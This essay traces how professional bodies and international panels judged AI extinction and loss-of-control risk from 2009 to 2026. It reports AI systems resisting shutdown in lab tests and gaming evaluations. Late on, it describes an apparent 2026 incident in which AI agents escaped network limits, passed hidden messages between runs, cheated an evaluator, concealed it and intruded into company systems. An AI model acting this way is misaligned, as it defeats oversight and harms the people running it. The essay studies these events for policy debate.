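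In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: whether a researcher studies current or much more advanced AI, whether the effects are immediate or lasting, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. For example, a government could use today's face recognition to suppress opposition for generations, which would be an extreme and lasting effect of existing technology, while a highly advanced AI system might do only minor harm.

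These distinctions help explain the dispute in the European group. Metzinger wanted extreme outcomes to count even when they were very uncertain, while the footnote gives more weight to how unrealistic many people found them. Calling one side "long-term" hides that they were arguing about how to treat uncertainty. The label also makes it easier to treat long-term and present concerns as rivals, as critics did in 2023 when they argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

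However, joining the agendas carries the same risk as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because researchers who justify all their work by its present benefits may neglect problems that appear only in far more capable systems.

### ARCHES and the case for naming extinction

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* examines 29 directions for technical research and how each might help prevent human extinction (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wrote it on their own behalf, so they did not need a committee to agree.

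In their preface, they write that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggest four possible reasons. First, the problem involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on. Second, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Third, most research relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, so people tend to explain the research in terms of those problems. Fourth, the idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational media reports kept drawing on those stories, which deterred some academics.

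The last reason matches how the 2009 and 2016 panels associated the fear with fiction. But Critch and Krueger offer it only as a possible factor, and they did not survey the academics who stayed away. Nor do they say whether those academics sincerely thought the subject was silly or wanted to protect their reputations because they feared colleagues would think them silly for studying it.

They responded to the association with science fiction by moving past it and analysing the subject properly. They concentrated on extinction instead of catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. They also listed poor public discussion of existential safety among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely.

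Naming extinction as a concern changes which technical questions researchers ask. Critch and Krueger accept that the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk, and that solving its safety problems could help later. But a technique that works only on weak systems could give people "a false sense of security". A researcher who wants to prevent extinction therefore has to ask whether a method would still work in a much more powerful system, while one who wants to improve a self-driving car has no particular reason to.

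They also argue that AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humans have, and humans could not stop the change. A system could do this without matching people at every intellectual task. Their agenda is therefore relevant even if human-level AI is far away, which had been the main reason for reassurance since 2009. They also consider many people sharing control of many systems, as well as one person instructing one machine.

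Critch and Krueger argue that if humans go extinct within a century, people will almost certainly have caused it, though they say they are not trying to show that extinction is likely. Humans have survived about 100 centuries of broadly similar natural conditions. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen in the next trial if it has not happened in *n* trials, gives 1/(*n* + 2). For the next century that is 1/102, or just under 1 percent. This is a rough upper limit on the risk from natural causes. It does not show the size of the human-made risk or AI's share of it.

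In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that machines better than humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction given as the example. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI risks, and 12 percent wanted less. These answers are guesses, and the respondents may not be typical, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that mainly novelists and futurists worried about extinction.

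### The Stanford report of 2021

AI100 published its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, in September 2021. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired a panel of 17 that included more social scientists and legal scholars than the 2016 panel had. The standing committee gave the panel a list of questions, including "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?"

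Near the start of its answer, the panel wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable and as society builds them into its infrastructure. It also pointed to new research on systems that depend less on explicit objectives, which people easily get wrong. Russell had been arguing for this approach, and his example of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner shows how an explicit objective can go wrong.

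The rest of the answer is mostly about harms that were already visible, and the panel did not discuss human extinction. It warned against techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can fix any problem, when it is only a tool. It also discussed courts that rely on statistical predictions about people, disinformation that threatens democracy, and medical systems that work worse for some groups of patients.

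This was still a marked change from the 2016 report. The new panel treated loss of control as a real and growing problem, without mentioning killer robots from the movies. But it gave the subject a few lines and no estimate of the risk. The wording of the question may partly explain this brief treatment, because "pressing" suggests harms that need attention now. A member who considered extinction the gravest danger could still have agreed that biased medical software was more pressing.

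## 2023 to 2024: professional bodies answer the extinction warnings

The Stanford panel wrote a few lines about loss of control in 2021. Eighteen months later, many of the field's best-known researchers were warning the public about it, and soon about human extinction. Professional bodies that had mostly set the subject aside had to respond to their own members.

### The two warnings

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which had more than 27,000 signatures by early May.

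The signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, but also whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The institute's 2015 letter had mentioned only "potential pitfalls". The signatories also quoted the 2017 Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care that matches its importance, and complained that nobody was doing so. They were now criticising companies for failing to meet a principle whose wording nearly everyone at Asilomar could accept.

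The second warning, a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, came on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, and says that no leaders from Meta had signed.

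The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for keeping it short. People who worried about the most severe risks found it hard to say so, and a short statement might make that easier. The center also wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know how many others were worried.

The new statement's brevity also left less to disagree about. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement had even less nuance, but it proposed no pause, and Altman signed it. It also gave no probability, date or policy, so Eliezer Yudkowsky could sign it alongside Ray Kurzweil, whom the 2009 panel had cited as an example of the utopian extreme.

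### The AAAI leaders' letter

In April, between the two warnings, nineteen current and former AAAI leaders published a letter called "Working together on our future with AI". They wrote that they wanted to provide "a balanced perspective" and did not mention the pause letter.

The AAAI leaders began with AI's benefits, such as cancer screening, weather prediction and the discovery of protein structures. They then raised concerns that AI systems might make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, give bad actors new tools and affect jobs. They did not mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction. They came closest when they asked AAAI's members to expand their work on safety and build on existing workshops about "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI".

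Like the 2009 panel, the leaders in 2023 turned to the near term, but they offered no opinion on the radical outcomes that the panel had called unlikely.

The signatories asked governments to pay for university research on large models, encourage risk assessment and regulate applications. They asked companies to let university researchers use their models and to share information about their safety work. Some of this would help in a catastrophic scenario, because outside researchers would struggle to study how to control a system they cannot access. It would also help the signatories' own profession, since most of them worked at universities.

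Seven of the nineteen had served on the 2009 panel: Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Tom Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and Manuela Veloso. Selman had also signed the pause letter, which included a question about losing control of civilisation, so the AAAI letter cannot have covered everything that worried him. In May, Selman, Horvitz and Mackworth signed the extinction statement. The longer list of signatories published by the Center for AI Safety includes three more members of the 2009 panel, David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman.

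Both chairs of the panel that had been "overall skeptical" of catastrophe had now called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This fits Selman's 2015 account of how faster progress had changed opinion in the field. It also shows how little a joint letter reveals about its signatories' individual views. Horvitz and Mackworth may have become more worried between April and May, but it seems more likely that the AAAI letter was limited to what nineteen colleagues were comfortable saying together.

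### The British Computer Society's letter

The British Computer Society, now officially BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is a professional body with around 70,000 members. It took a harder line, with a letter intended to counter "AI doom". It began inviting signatures on 7 June 2023, had 1,374 by 14 July, according to BCS, and published the letter on 18 July.

The three-sentence letter begins, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity." Its signatories predicted that AI would be a "transformative force for good" if people made the critical decisions well. They named no risks, but they wanted professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation, so that "Coded in Britain" could become a worldwide mark of quality.

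The BCS signatories took one side rather than a moderate position, whereas earlier committees had hedged. The 2009 panel was sceptical "overall", and the Stanford panel of 2016 ruled out only an "imminent" threat. BCS put no time limit on its denial and gave no argument for it. The same sentence also said that good results depend on good decisions, which weakens the denial because it raises the question of how bad the results of bad decisions could be.

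BCS opposed a pause. Its technical advisers argued that some countries and organisations would ignore one, and that bad actors would gain an advantage. That is a serious objection to the March letter, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

Rashik Parmar, the society's chief executive, said the signatories believed AI would become a "trusted co-pilot" and not the Terminator. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) took its headline from his remark that the letter showed the tech community did not believe in that scenario. The letter cannot show what the whole profession believes, because its signatories were about 1,400 people who chose to sign. Parmar wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI, as one would expect from the head of a professional institute.

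Some signatories had held this view for years, among them Luciano Floridi, who had reportedly threatened to leave the European expert group over its section on long-term concerns.

### The US advisory committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advised the US president. Its members came from technology companies, universities, civil society and the labour movement. According to the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), the committee's charter required it to cover "progress toward artificial general intelligence".

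NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023) consists of two sentences. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out AI's opportunities. It gave no opinion on how large the existential risk was, and it did not warn that present harms and commercial opportunities can equally crowd out a distant danger.

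This statement is compatible with the extinction statement, which James Manyika, a senior Google executive and the committee's vice chair, had signed in May.

In the same month NAIAC published a longer document with a different emphasis, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), based on a public hearing in August. It has a section on catastrophic risks, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts in ways its developers do not fully understand. The committee recorded that experts disagreed about whether superhuman AI is feasible, whether the risks are existential and how likely they are. It relayed suggestions for "kill switches" and for classified research on accidental losses of control that threaten national security. But the evidence was thin in places, and the passage on "uncontrolled growth" cites only a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics.

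By May 2024 the US government had set up an AI Safety Institute, and NAIAC advised it on what "safety" should cover. In *AI Safety* (2024), the committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", citing two of the fifteen experts it had consulted. Another of the fifteen, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, had signed both of the 2023 warnings. The committee cited him on phishing and on people who trust algorithms too much, perhaps just because those were the topics he chose to discuss.

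The committee wanted the new institute to treat safety as "an expansive field" that covers near-term and long-term risks, and both simple systems and the most advanced ones. It called for more research funding, noting that safety made up only about 2 percent of the world's AI studies. It particularly wanted tests of how AI affects people and society, because 86 percent of existing evaluations of generative AI measured only what the systems could do. It made no similar request for work on the catastrophic risks, although it had just said the evidence about them was weak.

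### Nature and the distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes its main charges in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The editors called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

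The distraction argument is most persuasive when it is about limited attention and legislative time. A parliament can pass only so many laws in a session, and a newspaper has one front page. Extinction makes a better story than a biased welfare algorithm, so it will tend to get more attention, and the people the algorithm harms usually have little power to draw that attention back. The companies responsible for present harms can also discuss a future danger without giving up much.

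Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote on the institute's website in mid-May that experts had been warning about AI's existing harms for years. They objected to "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI is affecting now. They also pointed to AI's environmental impact, citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day.

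A reply to the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that the company leaders who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They had not, so they presumably thought the danger was further off and less pressing than war, pandemics or climate change. This is a fair challenge to the companies, but a distant danger can still be urgent if the remedy takes decades to develop, and a company may keep its data centres running because it believes its rivals would carry on without it.

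The Wire Science reprinted an essay from the magazine Undark about why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". According to the essay, warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less sacrifice from AI companies than repairing the damage they already do. That may explain why some executives signed the warning, but not why professors such as Bengio and Russell did, or why they had also signed a letter asking those companies to stop work. Even if some signers had selfish motives, the warning could still be true.

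Others disputed that people have to choose between discussing extinction risk and discussing present harms. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) took the extinction risk seriously and argued that people should discuss both. People kept arguing after such replies that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and The Intercept published a version of this argument in September 2026.

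### An experimental test

The distraction argument depends partly on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, which an experiment should be able to detect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

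The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Hoes is unlikely to have biased the result in favour of people who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that welcomed the finding, criticised her for describing concern about extinction as "sci-fi doom".

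The experiments are strong evidence against the psychological version of the argument, although reading a few headlines differs from following the news for years. They provide much less evidence about scarcity, because a participant can be very worried about two things at once, but a ministry cannot spend the same million pounds on both. The experiments also did not examine how committees choose topics or editors choose front pages. To test for distraction in those decisions, researchers would have to compare budgets, hearings and laws before and after the warnings of 2023.

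Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that most addressed practical problems in current systems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Extinction evidently did not dominate peer-reviewed safety research. But they ran their search in November 2023, too early to catch much effect from that year's warnings, and left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extinction most. They also searched for the word "robust", which would bring in many ordinary engineering papers.

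Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried instead that tying safety to extinction could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures in general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh had herself signed the extinction statement.

The extinction warnings of 2023 may also have drawn less public attention away from present harms than critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to engage the public on AI policy, wrote that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

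### Price's low bar

Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* in reply to Nature's editorial. He was hardly neutral, since he had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and signed both warnings. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Readers can accept this argument without thinking that extinction is likely.

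Someone who ignores any expected loss smaller than *c* can ignore a harm of size *L* only if its probability is below *c*/*L*, so making the harm a thousand times larger makes that threshold a thousand times lower.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, and a NASA manager had asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, or 0.00007 expected deaths. A disaster that would kill eight billion people would have the same expected toll at a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion.

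Price suggests a far looser limit on the acceptable risk of AI wiping out humanity. His very crude upper bound is one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Even at that level, the expected toll would be 800 deaths.

A modest reason is therefore enough to justify investigating the risk of extinction, but setting it aside requires near certainty. Emergency rooms similarly admit many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is so much worse. Price thought Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain, especially when researchers as eminent as Russell disagreed with them.

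The obvious objection is that if a large enough harm makes any probability matter, people should hand their wallets to a stranger who threatens to destroy the world, a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and that decision-makers should rely on experts to filter out absurd claims.

Sceptics have a better objection, which is that those probabilities can't be trusted. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates of human extinction should start from zero because it has never happened. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a similar point about planning for a future whose unknowns multiply. If the numbers are only guesses, a government cannot use Price's principle to decide whether AI deserves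 more money than any other catastrophe that respectable experts warn about.

The appeal to a base rate of zero is weak. Nobody would survive to record a human extinction, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability above zero even for an event that has never been observed. Distrust of long forecasts is much better founded, but it also undermines confident dismissal, because a person who cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot know that it is below 1 in 10 million.

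The objection does limit what Price's principle can justify. Guesses are a poor basis for setting a research budget and a worse one for a long pause, which would do great harm if it delayed useful medicines. Investigation has much smaller downsides, and it is the only way to replace the guesses with something better.

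## 2023 to 2026: international panels that report disagreement

The letters that professional bodies published in 2023 showed little about how far their members disagreed. Governments then set up two international panels that stay moderate in a different way, by reporting where experts differ and not recommending particular policies. A panel can follow this procedure even if many of its members are alarmed.

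### The Bletchley mandate

The first panel writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had signed both of that year's warnings, so readers had some reason to expect an alarming report. The panel published an interim edition six months later, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Bengio wrote in the foreword that the British government's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" was important to him.

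Seventy-five experts contributed to the report. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel, which helped set the report's scope and later commented on a full draft. A separate group of senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who had signed both warnings, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who doubts that anyone can usefully estimate the chance of extinction.

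As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. In the European expert group of 2019, two members reportedly threatened to withdraw over long-term concerns. Such threats matter in a group that wants every member's name on the result. Bengio's team had more freedom. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say they incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate" and that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". A nominee could argue against including a risk but could not veto it. The drawback is that readers have to trust Bengio to be fair to views he does not share.

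The rule against policy recommendations probably makes agreement easier too. A government that opposes regulation can accept a finding about loss of control more readily if the report does not also call for a licensing system. But a committee that recommends nothing also gives up the most direct way of getting a risk studied, because it can point out gaps in the evidence but must leave others to decide which ones deserve funding.

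These rules did not keep every government involved. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel in 2024, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

### Loss of control in three editions

In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio and his team wrote that society might lose control of general-purpose AI, "although the likelihood of these scenarios is debated among researchers".

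The first full edition, in January 2025, reported the differing views separately. Some experts considered loss of control "implausible", some thought it "likely to occur", and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. It also reported broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose the risk. After the writers had finished the text, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model called o3, and Bengio, the chair, added a note that progress might stay fast or even speed up.

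According to the February 2026 edition, the doubters think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues also write that models had begun to tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". This weakens the argument about monitoring but has little bearing on the argument that AI will never develop the abilities.

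The 2026 edition also covers the idea behind an intelligence explosion, though in plainer words. It says it is plausible that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its recent rate or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The passage does not say which of the three paths is most likely.

### What "experts disagree" tells a reader

The 2024 phrase "debated among researchers" is useful because someone who has heard only one side learns from it that researchers have not settled the matter. A minister might have read only the British Computer Society's letter, which said that AI is not an existential threat, or only the extinction statement, which said that preventing extinction should be a global priority.

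But the same sentence also covers large effects on jobs and AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, so a reader cannot tell whether researchers disagree more about losing control of AI than about the other risks.

The phrase "debated among researchers" also omits how many researchers hold each view. It would apply to a group of 100 in which 50 put the chance of losing control at 10 percent and 50 put it at 0.1 percent. It would also apply if only five said 10 percent and the other 95 said 0.1 percent. The average estimate would be about 5 percent in the first case and about 0.6 percent in the second.

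In the next sentence, however, Bengio and his team say that the disagreement often comes from different expectations about society, the measures it might take and the speed of progress. These expectations can change an estimate of risk considerably. Suppose two researchers agree that the chance of losing control is 1 percent if companies and governments adopt strong safeguards and 20 percent if they do not. The first is 95 percent sure that they will, so her overall estimate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 percent. The second thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that they will, which gives an overall estimate of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20, or about 14 percent.

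The two researchers' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of seven, but they agree on every technical question, and both think that safeguards cut the risk twentyfold. A minister who hears only that the first researcher considers the risk low may decide that safeguards are unnecessary, when that researcher believes they are necessary.

The 2025 edition's wording shows that some people who worry about loss of control do not think it likely, a view close to the philosopher Huw Price's argument about low probabilities and large harms. The 2026 edition's wording lets readers revise their opinions when new evidence arrives, because someone who doubts the risk because they rely on monitoring should be troubled by an incident that monitoring missed.

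None of the three wordings specifies how many experts hold each view. Counting them would be hard because the result depends on who qualifies as an expert. The AAAI fellows Oren Etzioni polled in 2016 were a very different group from the conference participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Even so, a policymaker would learn more from a rough count with its flaws explained than from the word "some".

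### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created its own panel with resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. It appointed 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate covers only non-military AI and requires them to document scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements in a way that informs policy without prescribing it. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

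The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. The panel promised a "balanced" analysis, which it defined as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is better than defining balance as the midpoint between two extremes, because a report can be balanced even when the evidence points strongly one way. The members affirmed a broad consensus but did not have to endorse every point.

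The panel treats loss of control as a present problem for science. It writes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also describes a feedback loop. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. Systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control. The panel lists "self-improving agents" and "exponential acceleration of the technology" among possible long-term developments. It does not mention human extinction or give a probability for any of this.

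It also says very little about who disagrees, although documenting disagreement is part of its job. It attributes the expectation of acceleration to "some forecasters" but does not describe a group that doubts the danger. It does not include loss of control in its examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

The panel handles disagreement much better when it turns to the economy, where it gives the range of estimates, the median and the cause of the dispute. It reports that forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity over ten years range from under 1 percent to several percent, and that in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median economist expected US productivity to grow by about 1.2 percent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0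 percent if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology. Researchers could survey experts about loss of control in the same way, by asking for one estimate with strong safeguards and another without.

The co-chairs went further than the joint text in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, said that the risks to societies, to security "and to our species" were too high. As in 2015, people spoke more strongly under their own names than in a shared document. Bengio's remark matters less than the evidence that AI systems already break instructions, because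 scientists can rarely guarantee that a technology will cause no great harm.

The UN panel is not an independent check on the safety report. Bengio leads both, and panel members Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf had helped to write the safety report or advised on it. The panel also cites the 2026 safety report when it explains why policymakers may have to act before they have enough evidence.

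The writer Eryk Salvaggio argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the panel had become political while trying to be neutral. He objected to its definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act without mentioning the people who build and train them. This is a fair criticism of the definition, and officials do copy definitions into laws. It is less fair to the report as a whole, because the panel also writes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems and that private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

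### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The panel had said that its shorter thematic briefs might cover subjects such as the environment, child safety or the effectiveness of governance. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

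The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

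The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

The conclusion is modest, since one success never proves that the next attempt will succeed. Another line in the press release is more dramatic: "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The UN panel also defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The safety report counts only cases with no clear way to regain control, so an episode that people eventually stop could meet the panel's definition but not the report's.

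In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) endorsed the UN panel's conclusion that October, writing, "The panel's conclusion is ours too". They also report that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped the message board that the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues had no new evidence about whether AI can be controlled and relied on the panel's judgment. Their own argument is that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", and they want each developer to name a person who can stop a system. The panel had reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations, so others had to turn its findings into demands.

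Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability. They also questioned why it had picked this incident first, and complained that the panel was opaque. Virginia Dignum was one of the two members who had reportedly threatened to leave the European group.

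The panel acknowledged a corporate failure, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it considered the effects of current training methods the graver concern. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be negligent in how it trains and contains its agents. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent such failures, but if the technical problem is unsolved, punishing one escape may not make the next much less likely.

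### How much evidence to wait for

Both panels describe the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. In 2025 researchers argued about which mistake to fear more. They included two members of Bengio's own team, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Stephen Casper of MIT, who both belonged to the writing groups of the 2024 and 2026 editions.

Bommasani was a lead writer of the California expert report of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after vetoing a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Its experts wanted officials to base policy on evidence without waiting for a disaster. They accepted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, and pointed out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, outside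 evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar case that summer in the journal *Science*, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, and argued that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it.

The best reason for this approach is that a rule based on a poor guess can do harm and still miss the danger. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers then learn to improve smaller models by letting them compute for longer before answering, the law will burden some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Bommasani and others had also urged officials to ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a public library adds less danger than one that helps a novice past the step where most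 attempts fail.

Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also from 2025. They value evidence too, but they argue that it accumulates unevenly. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Researchers find it easier to measure a wrong answer than a slow change in society, and easier to document a familiar harm than an unprecedented one. A high standard of evidence that looks neutral will therefore systematically neglect some risks. Catastrophic risks are especially likely to be neglected, because the clearest evidence for one would be the catastrophe itself.

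They also warn that calls for more evidence have been used to delay action, as when tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s played down the need to act. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify, study and debate the risks. A government can ask a developer to document a model and report accidents without first having proof that the model is dangerous.

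The historical comparison with tobacco shows how companies can abuse a demand for more research, but it doesn't show that governments should act when the evidence really is thin. By the mid-1960s doctors already had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was disputing it. The argument about uneven evidence is stronger, and findings from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI support it. The panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

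In practice the two sides want many of the same things, including transparency, outside scrutiny and incident reports. But these measures work only if someone recognises what they see. A duty to report the strange traffic at OpenAI might have achieved little in May, when the engineers did not yet understand it.

The harder disagreement is about rules that forbid something, such as releasing a model that might escape control. Bommasani's side has the better argument when officials can wait for evidence and correct a mistake later, but Casper's side does if the mistake couldn't be corrected and some credible test or mechanism already points to the danger.

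## 2025 to 2026: AAAI and the Stanford study judge again

AAAI in 2009 and Stanford's hundred-year study in 2016 issued the best-known early assessments of catastrophic scenarios. Both returned to the subject while the international panels were at work, and neither repeated its earlier assessment.

### The AAAI panel of 2025

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose 24 experienced researchers to study where the field was heading. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, and met in person for one day in January. AAAI's *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* came out in March 2025. Its 17 chapters cover topics including reasoning, agents, hardware, sustainability, geopolitics and artificial general intelligence. Rossi wanted policymakers, funders and journalists to be able to read it, so the panel kept it non-technical.

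Seven of the 24 had served on the 2009 panel, including both its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Some of the others had taken opposite sides in public arguments. Oren Etzioni had concluded from his 2016 poll that experts saw no threat, and Stuart Russell had co-written the reply. Virginia Dignum had reportedly threatened to leave the European expert group over its section on long-term concerns.

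Each chapter had its own chair or chairs, and Russell and Vincent Conitzer chaired the one on ethics and safety. Both men had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. The other members could comment on the chapter, but it is better evidence of what AAAI was willing to publish in 2025 than of what all 24 members believed.

### Why the field avoided the subject

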